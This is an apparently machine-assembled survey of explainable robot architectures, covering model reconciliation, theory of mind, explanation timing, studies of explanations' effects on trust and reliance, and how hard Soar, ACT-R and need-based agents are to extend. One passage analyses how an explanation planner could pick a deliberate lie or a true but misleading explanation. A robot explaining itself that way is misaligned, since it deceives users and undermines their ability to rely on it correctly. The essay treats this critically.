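So far the robot has known exactly what the person's model contains. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed this in 2017 to keep the problem manageable, but acknowledged that a real robot would have to learn the model. One partial solution is to learn only how odd a plan will seem to the person. The 2021 work describes a regression model called *explicability distance*, which estimates this oddness from how much a plan differs from the plans the person expects. A planner can use the estimate to avoid surprising people, but a single score doesn't identify which belief they lack.

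Another option is to keep several possible models of the person, each with a probability. Suppose the home robot estimates a 30% chance that the person knows about the solar charging and, independently, an 80% chance that they know about the chair. Saying nothing would then have a 24% chance of being enough. Mentioning only the solar charging would have an 80% chance, and mentioning both facts would always be enough. The robot might reasonably mention the solar charging first and explain the chair only if the person asks a follow-up question.

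Some of these probabilities can come from what the person has seen. In the Sally–Anne test, a psychological test for children, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs expects Sally to look in the basket. Similarly, a robot can infer that someone who was out when the chair moved probably doesn't know about it. In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) built a robot that fetches several items and uses Bayesian inference to track where the person believes each one is and in what order they want them. In a study with 110 people, taking these beliefs and desires into account made the robot's behaviour more transparent and reduced misunderstandings.

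A robot can also keep track of what it has already explained. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025), a language model extracts a list of facts from each explanation the user hears. The probability that the user still remembers a fact after time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of forgetting. In the best version, the system writes a full explanation, searches the list for related facts, and shortens the explanation only if it finds some. One week after the first conversation, explanations were 39% shorter on familiar topics and 2.5% shorter on new ones. After a month, they were 26% and 4% shorter. A simpler version that put the whole list into the prompt shortened explanations by about 65% on both familiar and new topics, so it also cut information the user had not yet heard.

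Gebellí and colleagues simulated all these conversations, so nobody knows yet whether the shorter explanations still make sense to people. *Using Theory of Mind in Explanations for Fostering Transparency in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a 2023 study with 143 participants that gives some reason to worry. Participants found the robot more transparent when it explained itself than when it didn't, but they gave lower ratings to explanations that took account of what they already knew. Perhaps they liked having their beliefs confirmed, or perhaps the tailored explanations left out something they wanted. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result of Angelopoulos and colleagues, whose robot used people's beliefs to decide what to do rather than what to leave out of an explanation.

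### Noticing that someone is puzzled

The robot also has to know when to explain. Stange and Kopp, in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, describe three ways to find out: the person can press a button, they can ask aloud, or the robot can use a model of the person to estimate whether they will understand. Buttons and questions depend on the person taking the initiative, and the participants who met the Bielefeld robot were hesitant to ask.

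Estimating a person's surprise is useful because it helps predict whether they want an explanation. In the kitchen survey by Wang and colleagues, each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). One more point would raise a 50% chance of wanting an explanation to 77%. Their robot keeps a list of the actions each user expects, which is easy to program but records only the order of actions, not the reasons for them. With such a list, once the home robot had explained one trip to the balcony, it would treat all later trips as expected, even one at night to look for a cup.

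The alternative of watching the person's face worked badly in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025). The study used recordings of 40 people talking to a robot that deliberately interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After each exchange, the person pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. The best vision model scored 0.48 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The same approach scored 0.78 on short clips of people looking obviously confused, so it could recognise confusion when people showed it.

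Janssens and colleagues then asked 17 people to judge 20 of the exchanges from silent video. The judges were right 56% of the time, but would have been right 70% of the time if they had always answered "no mistake". People evidently often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The people in the videos may have reacted less visibly because they could report mistakes with the button. A robot that could also listen might do better, but one that waits for a visible reaction will miss many people who need an explanation.

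### Letting a language model find the gap

When the person does ask, the wording of the question reveals something about their model. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use this to avoid storing a model of the person at all. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why it can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model matches the words against the robot's own records in four steps:

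1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
2. Can it already do what the user is asking about? If so, it tells them.
3. Does it currently see such an object?
4. Is an unmet condition preventing the action? If not, the robot says that it never learned the action.

The user can also correct the robot. If it says it can't open the microwave because the door is already open, and the user replies that the door is shut, the robot overwrites its belief.

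On 40 test situations, each run three times, the system explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet conditions 79% of the time. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's records. The robot had stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. A short dictionary of such names raised the score to 92%. A model that saw the camera image but not the robot's records did worse on every test. Besch and colleagues used a small model from 2025, so a newer one might make fewer of these mistakes. They haven't yet tested the system with users. It also answers only questions about why something can't happen, leaving explanations of why a plan is the best one, as in the balcony case, for future work.

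*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models match people on static tests of reasoning about beliefs, but that the connection between what they represent about beliefs and how they plan is brittle. Besch and colleagues' system doesn't rely much on that connection because the developers have already decided what to check and in what order, so the fixed steps probably help.

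### When the robot is wrong, or the explanation is

Standard model reconciliation treats the robot's model as correct. On its third evening, the home robot still believed that the charger was in the hall, while the person knew it was behind the sofa. If the robot had used this method to explain its trip to the hall, it would have tried to replace the person's true belief with its own false one.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) doesn't assume that either the robot or the person is right. Each has a set of facts, and when the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't predict, a language model works out which side is missing a fact. The aim is for each to predict the other's behaviour closely enough. The paper proposes an experiment about hosting a dinner party but reports no results.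 Both sides' facts in that experiment would be incomplete but correct, so it wouldn't test what happens when the two disagree about where the charger is. It is also unclear how people will react when the robot is right and corrects them. *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether people accept such corrections.

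A robot could also give a false explanation on purpose. Suppose it said it was going to check whether the balcony door was locked. Changing only the goal in the person's model would make the trip look optimal. The true explanation needs two changes, so a search for the shortest explanation would choose the lie if the rules allowed it. Requiring every change to agree with the robot's model rules this out. Chakraborti and colleagues point out in the 2017 paper that a planner without this requirement could deceive people, which raises serious ethical concerns.

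Convincing the person is therefore a poor test of an explanation. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) gives another reason to doubt this test, because a language model that can persuade people without planning around their beliefs may convince someone without understanding what they got wrong.

An explanation can also mislead when its facts are true. Suppose a neighbour is sitting on the balcony and the robot went there mainly for company. The facts about the sunlight and the chair still make the balcony look like the best place to recharge, so the explanation passes the test for completeness even though recharging wasn't the main reason for the trip. The test only checks the person's model, so to detect this, the robot would have to set its need for contact to zero and run its own decision again.

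## Do explanations help people understand and rely on such agents?

An explanation can name the true cause of a decision and fit what the person already knows without helping them. Suppose the home robot drives up to the armchair and says, "My battery was low, and I wanted some company." The person may find this charming but be no better at predicting what the robot will do tomorrow. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on explanations like this one, and the results seem to conflict because the experiments measured different things.

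### Five different outcomes

| Outcome | How a researcher could measure it with the home robot |
|---|---|
| Liking | Ask the person to rate an explanation, or to choose between two |
| Felt understanding | Ask whether they understand why the robot came over |
| Prediction | Describe a new evening and ask what the robot will do |
| Trust | Ask how much they trust the robot |
| Correct reliance | See whether they go along with its good decisions and overrule its bad ones |

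A questionnaire can measure liking, felt understanding and trust in a few minutes. Testing whether people can predict what an agent will do, and whether they rely on it correctly, takes more work because the researcher needs a task with right and wrong answers. This is probably why studies collect ratings much more often than they run such tests.

An explanation that succeeds on one outcome may not succeed on another. If the robot explains that it puts away everything on the floor except furniture, the person can predict what will happen to the next jigsaw, but they will trust the robot less and may not like the explanation much.

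### Goals or beliefs?

Many early studies measured which explanations people liked. A BDI agent can explain a trip to the charger with a goal ("I want to recharge") or with a belief ("My battery is at 20%"). In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues compared three studies of this choice. In the two firefighting studies, experts preferred goals and laypeople preferred beliefs. Participants in the third study, which was about cooking, all knew how to cook, and they preferred goals. Harbers and colleagues suggest that expertise makes the difference, perhaps because an expert who hears the goal can work out the circumstances.

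In *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein (2020) compared 19 children aged 8 to 11 with 19 parents at a camp for families affected by diabetes. A small humanoid robot described nine things it had done to help a fictional child called Jimmy, and offered two explanations for each. For example, it had told Jimmy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was too low. The goal explanation was that the robot wanted to teach Jimmy how to cope with low blood sugar, and the belief explanation was that Jimmy didn't yet know how to correct it. Participants picked the explanation that better helped them understand the action, so their choices measure something between liking an explanation and feeling that they understand.

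The median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions and the median adult for seven. Both groups chose goals significantly more than half the time, and adults chose them significantly more often than children (p = 0.042). Kaptein suggests that adults want to know the purpose of what they are taught, while children may be keener to take the robot's perspective. But the groups were small and their medians differed by only one action, which is weak grounds for giving children a different kind of explanation. Both groups' preference for goals fits the expertise hypothesis, since these families knew a lot about diabetes.

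The kitchen survey by Wang and colleagues fits it less well. Those participants were presumably familiar with kitchens too, but they gave a very low rating to explanations that stated only a high-level goal, probably because the goal was too far removed from the action. Kaptein's robot named the goal directly above the action in its goal tree, whereas "I want to clean the kitchen" is far above opening the dishwasher. If so, "I want to recharge" could be a good explanation for going to the charger, and "I want to satisfy my needs" a useless one.

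Which explanations people prefer may also depend on how they see the robot. Kopecka, Such and Luck study how the perceived usefulness of belief, goal and combined explanations varies with the user's characteristics, including how rational and autonomous they think a household robot is. However, perceived usefulness still measures how much people like an explanation.

### Robots that mention their needs

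The Bielefeld group ran three studies on explanations like the home robot's, in which participants rated the robot's behaviour. Stange and Kopp (2020), in *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations*, varied how surprising and how desirable the robot's behaviour was. The robot stated its action, its intention or its need, or combined two of these in a causal explanation. Every type of explanation made the behaviour seem more understandable and more desirable. Causal explanations helped most and also did more than the other types to justify the behaviour.

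In Stange and Kopp's study, stating the action alone worked about as well as giving a reason alone. This is odd, because "I am driving towards you" adds little to what a viewer can already see. Part of the benefit may therefore come from hearing the robot say something sensible about itself, whatever the content. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, people rated the action alone as the least useful kind of explanation. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues asked about the explanation, while Stange and Kopp asked about the behaviour.

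Further analysis of the 2020 data suggested that the robot's needs did not adequately justify its behaviour, which is awkward for an architecture built around needs. Stange and Kopp (2021), in *Effects of Referring to Robot vs. User Needs in Self-Explanations*, therefore tested whether people would respond better if the robot cited the user's needs, as in "I came over because you needed company." In general, these explanations made undesirable behaviour no more understandable, desirable or justified than explanations citing the robot's needs. Participants also found the robot no more likeable, trustworthy or mindful, though the effects differed between behaviours.

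This result is disappointing for the designers, but it has a good side. If citing the user's needs had reliably raised trust, developers would have had a reason to make robots claim that they always act for the user's sake.

In the group's remaining study, *Explaining Before or After Acting?*, Stange and Kopp (2021) had a robot explain an undesirable behaviour either before or after carrying it out. They preregistered their hypotheses and expected the early explanation to help, but participants found the behaviour less desirable when the robot explained it beforehand. In exploratory analyses, participants who heard the early explanation felt less uncertain about what would happen next, but they also felt less in control, trusted the robot less and were less inclined to have contact with it.

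*Timing Matters*, a more recent study, reports that earlier research found that explanations before an action improve trust and understanding. The results may differ because the behaviour in the Bielefeld study was undesirable. A person who is told that the home robot is about to fetch the cup can carry on reading, but if they are told that it is about to interrupt their phone call and they can't stop it, the warning mainly makes them annoyed sooner. A robot that gives people time to object before it acts might avoid this, which would be easy to test.

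### Contrastive answers, full answers and no answer

Michael Winikoff's experiment in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* is the most informative of these studies, partly because it included a group that got no explanations. Participants recruited online read about a pancake-making robot, adapted from an earlier cooking agent by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, and about search-and-rescue drones, with three scenarios for each system. Of the other two groups, one read full explanations of what the system did, and the other read contrastive explanations, which include only the factors that separate the action from a particular alternative, or foil.

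Of 161 people who responded, 12 failed both attention checks and 18 failed one. Winikoff excluded another 27 because their answers to a short question about trust didn't match their answers to a longer set. (This rule might also exclude somebody whose trust changed in the meantime.) That left 104 people, or about 35 in each group. Their median trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was:

| | Contrastive | Full | None |
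|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drones | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

Two passages in the paper give the two medians for full explanations in opposite orders. The proceedings version has the same mismatch, and the supplement doesn't settle which order is right. The ranking of the three groups is the same either way.

Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and the drones (p = 0.04). But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation, so giving people full explanations might not have increased their trust.

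Trust in the agents also correlated with people's general trust in technology, at 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drones.

Winikoff also asked whether each action was what the system should have done. Contrastive answers made people more confident than full ones did in two of the pancake scenarios. More surprisingly, in two other scenarios, people who read full answers were significantly less confident than people who were given no explanation. At the end of the survey, all participants saw both answers for each scenario and said which they preferred.

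| What the system did | Reasons in the full answer | Preferred answer | Belief that the action was right, full answer against none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | Contrastive | No significant difference |
| Mixed the batter by hand | 3 | Contrastive | No significant difference |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | 4 | Full | Lower with the full answer |
| Flew towards a charging station | 4 | Full | Lower with the full answer |
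| Gave supplies to a rescuer | 7 | No clear preference | No significant difference |
| Flew towards the supply depot | 7 | No clear preference | No significant difference |

In the spatula and charging scenarios, people therefore preferred the kind of answer that had lowered confidence in the action. Winikoff notes that Amitai and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch between preference and effectiveness in a different setting. A designer who chose explanations by popularity could easily pick less effective ones.

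The evidence on understanding is weak. Participants reported understanding the system significantly better with contrastive answers in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.041). Six independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about a quarter of the time even if the answers made no difference. Ratings of explanation quality and level of detail did not differ significantly in any scenario. Winikoff took the question about understanding from *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020), so its limits were already known.

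### When children ignored the advice

Nearly all these participants watched or read about a system briefly. Kaptein also followed 48 Dutch and Italian children with diabetes, aged 6 to 14, who used a health app at home for two and a half to three months. A virtual robot in the app asked quiz questions, gave tips and suggested activities. Each child alternated between three conditions. In one, the robot explained its behaviour by stating a goal, such as wanting the child to learn to recognise high blood sugar. In another, it expressed the same goal with emotion, saying it would be happy if the child learned this. In the third, it gave no explanation.

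The explanations made no significant difference to how long children played the quiz or how many extra tips they requested, but children followed the robot's suggestions less often when it gave an explanation. They took the suggested activity 23% of the time without an explanation, 7% with a plain explanation and 11% with an emotional one. The combined figure for both kinds of explanation was 9%, significantly below 23% (p = 0.011). Only 15 children contributed to this comparison, and their behaviour varied a lot, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

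The emotional wording itself made no significant difference, although a designer of a robot with needs might expect "I would be happy" to motivate people more than "I want". Kaptein had found in another experiment that people often mention emotions when they explain how a robot copes with a distressing situation, but people who use emotional language naturally are evidently not always moved by it.

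Kaptein offers three possible reasons for the drop: children may not have read the longer text, they may have thought they already knew what the activity would teach them, or the explanation may have made them stubborn. The first seems the weakest. The suggestion was always at the top of a list of four activities, so a child who picked at random would have followed it 25% of the time. Skipping the text should therefore have left the rate close to 23%, unless it also made children close the list more often.

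It seems more likely that children read the explanation and decided against the activity. Most activities served several learning goals, and the app picked one at random to mention. A child who had already mastered that goal had a sensible reason to choose something else, even if the activity was valuable for a goal the robot hadn't mentioned.

This experiment measured what children did, which is a big improvement on asking them for ratings. But it measured how often they followed suggestions without checking whether each suggestion was good for that child. The 23% is better than the 9% only if following the suggestions helped the children learn more.

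### Why would an explanation make things worse?

Winikoff guesses that full answers were too long or too complex. Davies and Esfandiari likewise take the result as a sign that agents should give the smallest sufficient set of reasons. The spatula answer supports this a little, since two of its four reasons, wanting to cook pancakes and wanting to make pancakes, are nearly the same.

However, the results for the longest answers don't fit the idea that length alone lowered confidence. The full answers about delivering supplies and flying to the depot had seven reasons each and didn't significantly lower confidence, while the two full answers that did had only four. With about 35 people in each group, the study could have missed a real drop for the longer answers, but the effect of length should have been clearest there. People who read full answers also didn't rate the level of detail significantly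 differently from those who read contrastive ones. And Winikoff and Sidorenko had found evidence that single-factor answers can be too short, so cutting an explanation to one reason isn't a safe remedy.

A poorly chosen foil is a better explanation for people's preferences. In the spatula scenario, the contrastive answer was "I did this because I have a spatula." The algorithm left out the fact that the first side was ready because the foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it. Winikoff points out that participants who hadn't thought of throwing the pancake would find this answer odd.

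The charging scenario is an even clearer case of a bad foil. The drone's battery was low, and it flew towards a charging station although it had accepted a request to guide a rescuer. The contrastive answer was that it flew there instead of charging its battery because it was not at the station. Hardly anybody would have asked why the drone didn't charge before it arrived. People would have wanted to know why it left the rescuer, and the contrastive answer left out the reason, which was the low battery. Unsurprisingly, most people preferred the full answer. But a bad foil can't explain why full answers lowered confidence compared with no answer, since full answers don't use a foil.

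Another possibility is that the explanations drew attention to real flaws. In the charging scenario, the full answer included the reason "I have not received any new requests," just after participants had read that the drone had accepted one. "New" may have meant anything after that request, but the wording could make readers wonder whether the drone had forgotten the rescuer. Somebody who read no explanation might have assumed the drone had a good reason to leave. In the supplies and depot scenarios, the full answers mentioned a task to *guide* the rescuer, though the request was to *deliver* supplies. If participants noticed this mismatch, they had good reason to doubt the system.

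No such flaw is visible in the spatula answer, but the survey itself may have contributed to the loss of confidence there. People who got an explanation answered a set of questions about its quality before they said whether the system had acted correctly, while the group without explanations went almost straight to that question. Asking people to inspect the reasons for flipping a pancake may make them suspicious of an action they would otherwise have accepted. The contrastive group answered the same questions without a significant loss of confidence, so the survey can't fully explain the loss. A future study could give the group without explanations some neutral text to rate.

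Each of these accounts fits only some of the results, and each suggests a different remedy. If length is the problem, the home robot should say less. If the foil is the problem, the robot should find out what the person expected. If the explanation has exposed a flaw in the robot, a developer should fix that flaw rather than change the explanation.

### When lower trust is the right result

Suppose the home robot is right in 80% of its decisions, and the person can let each decision stand or overrule it. Let $q$ be the share of decisions that are right, $a$ the share of right decisions the person accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong decisions they accept. The share of cases in which they respond correctly is:

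$$\text{correct reliance} = qa + (1 - q)(1 - b)$$

Here are three possible outcomes, with made-up numbers:

| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | All decisions accepted | Correct reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Explanations that reveal mistakes | 95% | 40% | 84% | 88% |
| Explanations that merely put the person off | 84% | 84% | 84% | 70% |

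Both kinds of explanation reduce acceptance of the robot's decisions from 100% to 84%, but one makes people better at using the robot and the other makes them worse. A researcher couldn't tell the two apart by recording only how often people accepted the decisions, or by asking only about overall trust.

For the same reason, higher trust isn't automatically good. Winikoff describes the systems in the experiment as trustworthy, so the higher trust after contrastive answers counts in favour of those answers. With a faulty system, the same increase would be dangerous, because a short answer could leave out the forgotten rescuer as easily as it leaves out the drone's low battery.

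### Testing prediction and reliance

Neither Kaptein nor Winikoff asked people to predict an agent's next action or gave them a deliberately faulty agent to catch. The published results of the Bielefeld studies are also ratings. After an early explanation, participants felt less uncertain about what a robot would do next, but this doesn't show that they could predict it correctly.

Some related research comes closer to answering this question. Winikoff reports that Omeiza and colleagues (2021) found that contrastive explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour didn't significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations. But people who received them were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. The rescue game by Chakraborti and colleagues tested one part of correct reliance, because players lost points for misjudging a route.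 Mayne and colleagues (2026) measured prediction, but both the agents and the observers were language models.

The same kind of test would work for the home robot. A researcher could describe a new evening, with the battery at 30% and a visitor on the sofa, and ask two groups to predict what the robot would do. Only one group would have heard the robot's explanations beforehand. If 55% of the predictions were right without explanations and 70% with them, the explanations would have removed a third of the errors.

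Robots that choose partly at random, however, need a different test of understanding. In the worked example from CLARION, even somebody who knew all the numbers behind the home robot's choice would predict it correctly only half the time, so a person who understands the robot perfectly could appear to be guessing. Researchers should therefore ask participants how likely each action is and compare their answers with the robot's actual probabilities.

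## Why are these architectures hard to extend, and what makes it easier?

A person who has learned to predict the home robot's behavior may have to relearn it after a software update. Suppose the developer adds a third need, relaxation, which the robot satisfies by standing quietly on its charger. The developer doesn't change the code for energy and social contact, but the robot stops coming over to the person in the evening.

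### Knowledge, needs and components

How hard an extension is depends mostly on how much of the existing agent has to take account of it.

| Extension | Example | What the developer adds | What may need revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A rule that unfinished jigsaws stay on the floor | The rule | Other rules that match in the same situations |
| A need | Relaxation | A starting level, a growth rate, a weight, and the effect of every strategy on it | The weights of the old needs |
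| A component | A memory for past episodes | The component, its connections, and knowledge of when to use it | The decision trace, and whatever settles conflicts between components |

A component is easiest to add when it can use a connection that already exists. TacAir-Soar, the simulated fighter pilot, already took orders over simulated radio. In *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison describe how its developers added voice commands by using commercial software to turn speech into text messages and sending these over the same radio. After five minutes of training in the vocabulary, a new pilot could lead the simulated aircraft into combat.

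A memory for past episodes takes more work to add. In Soar, as Langley and colleagues describe it, the agent searches this memory deliberately while working on a subgoal. Existing rules contain no such searches, so a developer who adds the memory also has to write rules for using it.

### A new need changes old decisions

The Bielefeld robot chooses the action with the lowest score in its planning formula. Charging scored 0.585, and approaching the user scored 0.485. A designer could add a need for relaxation that starts at 0.5 and has a weight of 1. This need would grow by 0.05 during either action, and charging would lower it by 0.4.

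| Strategy | Old score | Relaxation afterwards | Its square | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.585 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.6075 |
| Approach the user | 0.485 | 0.55 | 0.3025 | 0.7875 |

The robot now charges, although every number for energy and contact is the same as before.

Other evenings change too. With two needs, the robot served whichever was greater. If $r$ is the need for relaxation, and no need would fall below zero, the same arithmetic shows that the robot now approaches the user only when

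$$\text{contact} - \text{energy} > 0.8r - 0.12$$

When $r$ is 0.5, the need for contact has to exceed the need for energy by more than 0.28, but here the difference is only 0.1.

The developer could reduce the weight of the new need. A weight below about 0.36 restores the old choice on this evening, but if relaxation rises to 0.9, the weight has to be below 0.17. A weight small enough to protect every old decision would make the new need almost pointless. *Constructivist Robots Assembling Value-Based Decision Heuristics* (Olson, 2025) gives a similar example from robot navigation, where engineers struggle to weight the different kinds of cost on a robot's map.

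The number of entries also grows. The Bielefeld robot's seven needs and six strategies already make 42 possible effects of a strategy on a need. An eighth need adds six more, along with its own growth rate and weight, and a seventh strategy would then add eight. In CLARION, a new goal needs sixteen relevance numbers, one for each drive. Most of these entries will be zero, but someone has to decide which ones, and some connections are easy to miss. For example, charging could affect relaxation if the charger is in the quietest corner of the house.

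Thresholds can cause the same trouble as sums. In *A Structural Simulation Framework for Cognitive Systems*, Saukkio, Plosila and Haghbayan (2025) simulate a pet robot that needs food and play. It goes to eat when hunger passes 0.7, and it goes to play when the need for play passes 0.8, but only if hunger is below 0.2. So the rule for playing already depends on hunger. If the designers added a need for rest, they would have to decide whether rest can interrupt a meal and whether play has to wait for rest. If priorities are set pair by pair, two needs require one such decision, seven require 21, and an eighth adds seven more.

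Saukkio and colleagues call their framework scalable, and this is plausible for skills. Eating and playing share one movement step, so the sequence for playing needs only one step of its own. But the team simulated only these two needs, for about 2,000 time steps, and didn't try adding a third.

### Rules that work separately but not together

Rules also interact, and developers have no simple formula for predicting how. In Soar, a new rule may propose an operator that ties with an old one, or reject an operator that the agent used to rely on. Rules that Soar learns can also keep the agent from using knowledge added later. Suppose the home robot once resolved a tie between fetching and charging, and Soar compiled the result into a rule. If the developer later adds better knowledge for resolving such ties, the compiled rule still fires first and prevents the tie, so the robot never uses the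 new knowledge.

ACT-R chooses one rule at a time. According to Langley and colleagues, it multiplies the value of the goal by the rule's probability of success, subtracts the rule's expected cost, adds some noise, and picks the rule with the highest result. A new rule with optimistic estimates can therefore displace an old one that worked well.

The number of possible interactions between rules grows faster than the number of rules. In *Building Large Learning Models with Herbal*, Paik, Kim and colleagues describe an ACT-R model of a person working on a spreadsheet, which has 541 rules and therefore 146,070 pairs of rules. Most pairs will never match in the same situation, but a developer who adds a rule has to find out which existing rules can match alongside it. Paik and colleagues write that models in Soar and ACT-R have often been difficult to maintain, extend or merge.

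TacAir-Soar is a large system, with thousands of rule firings per run. According to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999), it could fly most of the US military's missions for fixed-wing aircraft, and it flew all the fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour exercise in 1997.

In a training exercise the following year, TacAir-Soar flew over 200 sorties in five days alongside human trainees. In the first two days, its aircraft shot down more enemies than the trainees did. Nielsen and colleagues were pleased with its flexibility, but the aircraft were too busy fighting to carry out their own bombing missions. The trainees were supposed to protect them, and as the trainees improved, the simulated aircraft almost always reached their targets. The balance between self-defence and the mission therefore depended on the skill of other pilots, and a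 developer testing either behaviour separately would have missed this.

Nielsen and colleagues also describe a simulated wingman that drifted out of sight because its human leader gave imprecise orders. When the leader told it to turn, the wingman asked for an authentication code and flew straight on. It was following a sensible procedure for verifying unknown directives, but the procedure kept it from obeying its leader.

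Extra rules can also slow an agent down. PRODIGY, an architecture from the 1980s and 1990s, learns rules that guide its planning, but keeps only those that make problem-solving more efficient over time. It also stores what actions do separately from advice about when to choose them. If the home robot worked this way, a developer who added "open the curtains" would describe only the action's conditions and effects, and the planner would work out when it was useful.

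### Learning goals from an expert

Goal-driven autonomy needs knowledge at every step. An agent can detect a discrepancy only if its model produces an expectation to compare with what happens, and it can respond only if it has a suitable goal. In ARTUE, the ship-controlling agent, experts wrote the rules that link situations to goals and set the goals' priorities, so ARTUE had no rule for situations the experts hadn't thought of.

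Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, extended ARTUE so it could learn which goals to select by asking an expert. Their agent, T-ARTUE, starts with no cases. When it meets a discrepancy, it reuses the goal from the most similar past case. The less similar that case is, the more likely T-ARTUE is to ask the expert instead. Each answer becomes a new case, which stores the situation, the discrepancy, its explanation, the goal and the goal's importance.

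The difficulty is that a case contains 40 to 70 facts, of which usually only one to five matter. Suppose the home robot stores 50 facts about an evening when the person fell asleep on the sofa and an expert told it to stay in the kitchen. The only two that matter are that the person is asleep and that they are in the living room. T-ARTUE measures similarity as the weighted share of stored facts that hold again, apart from an adjustment for the goal's importance. On a second evening, both important facts hold along with 28 others, while on a third evening only those 28 others hold.

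| Weights | Similarity when the person is asleep | Similarity when they are awake elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All facts at 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Two important facts at 1, the others at 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

With equal weights, the robot can hardly tell the two evenings apart. T-ARTUE adjusts the weights by finding combinations of facts that occur in at least three cases with the same goal. It turns these into rules and asks the expert which are correct. After a trial, the expert can also review its decisions, recommend a different goal, or point out that it relied on the wrong facts. For example, if T-ARTUE seeks shelter partly because of a helicopter's position, the expert can tell it that only the signs of a storm matter.

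Powell and colleagues trained T-ARTUE on two scenarios, with 30 trials each and ten repetitions. It reached 90% of the performance of ARTUE, which used expert-written rules, after five trials of a submarine hunt and after 15 trials of a scenario with a storm and an iceberg. It asked an average of 26.9 questions in the first scenario and 11.2 in the second.

These are modest numbers of questions, but the expert was a program that always had the right answer and, in the main test, criticised every mistake. Learning took longer with less criticism, and with none T-ARTUE sometimes failed catastrophically, because an early wrong assumption made it confident in situations where it should have asked. People in a real household would probably correct only some mistakes, since they overlook others and get tired of correcting them. T-ARTUE also learns only when to adopt a goal. The expert has to choose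 from goal types the planner already accepts, so somebody still has to program new ones.

### Keeping the designer's reasons

Another remedy is to let developers write at a higher level than individual rules. In Herbal, a modelling language from Penn State, they describe an agent's states, operators and conditions, and a compiler produces the Soar rules. They can also record why they created each part. In *An architectural overlay*, Ritter and Haynes explain that Herbal uses these reasons to answer questions about what a part is for and how the agent works. Herbal also supports questions about why something else didn't happen. Ritter and Haynes chose the types of question after studying what people asked while using a Soar agent's awareness display.

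Such a record could have prevented the trouble with the jigsaw. If the developer had written, "Things on the floor have usually been dropped," the next developer would probably have seen that an unfinished jigsaw is an exception. The person could also have received a better answer than "the jigsaw was out of place". MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children also had no recorded reason.

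Ritter and Haynes give speed-ups for two similar compilers from the same project, Herbal for Soar and G2A for ACT-R, but the figures are clearly rough. They estimate that developers work three to seven times faster in Herbal than in plain Soar, based partly on one undergraduate who was taking about three minutes per rule by the end of a medium-sized model. At that point people had used Herbal only for systems of 10 to 100 rules. For G2A, the report gives two versions of what appears to be one comparison. In one, G2A reduced about 60 hours of work to 30 minutes, and in the other it reduced about 40 hours to two hours.

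The spreadsheet model is a larger test. Two people built it with Herbal in four hours, and Paik and colleagues calculate a rate of 0.9 minutes per rule, about 20 times faster than writing in Soar. But the compiler generated many of those rules from a description of the task. It also generated a novice version of the model with only 9 rules and 542 items in memory, and the same working time divided by 9 is 53 minutes per rule. Herbal may still save a lot of time, but minutes per rule measures this poorly. The task was also a sequence of 14 subtasks, with little of the competition between behaviours that made TacAir-Soar hard to predict. Nobody timed additions to a finished agent, the most important test of extensibility.

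### Adding knowledge only where reasoning fails

T-ARTUE asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. Mohan Sridharan's robots first try to reason with their existing knowledge, and learn when that fails. Sridharan's *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models* describes one that judges from images whether a stack of objects is stable.

1. The robot tries to answer with the logical knowledge it already has.
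2. If it can't answer, or gets a training example wrong, it selects the relevant images and the regions of interest in them.
3. It trains a model on those examples to make the decision.
4. It also extracts new knowledge from them with a decision tree, in the form of objects, actions and rules about how the world changes.
5. It merges the new knowledge with the old and uses both the next time.

If the home robot had this ability, it might learn from a few collapses that a wide object on a narrow one tends to fall. The developer could read this rule, and the robot could cite it when someone asks why it refused to stack the plates on a cup. Sridharan reports that the robot can answer causal, contrastive and counterfactual questions. He also reports better performance than systems using only deep networks, with far fewer resources. A related project on teamwork with unfamiliar partners needed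 about 5,000 training examples, while other methods needed several hundred thousand.

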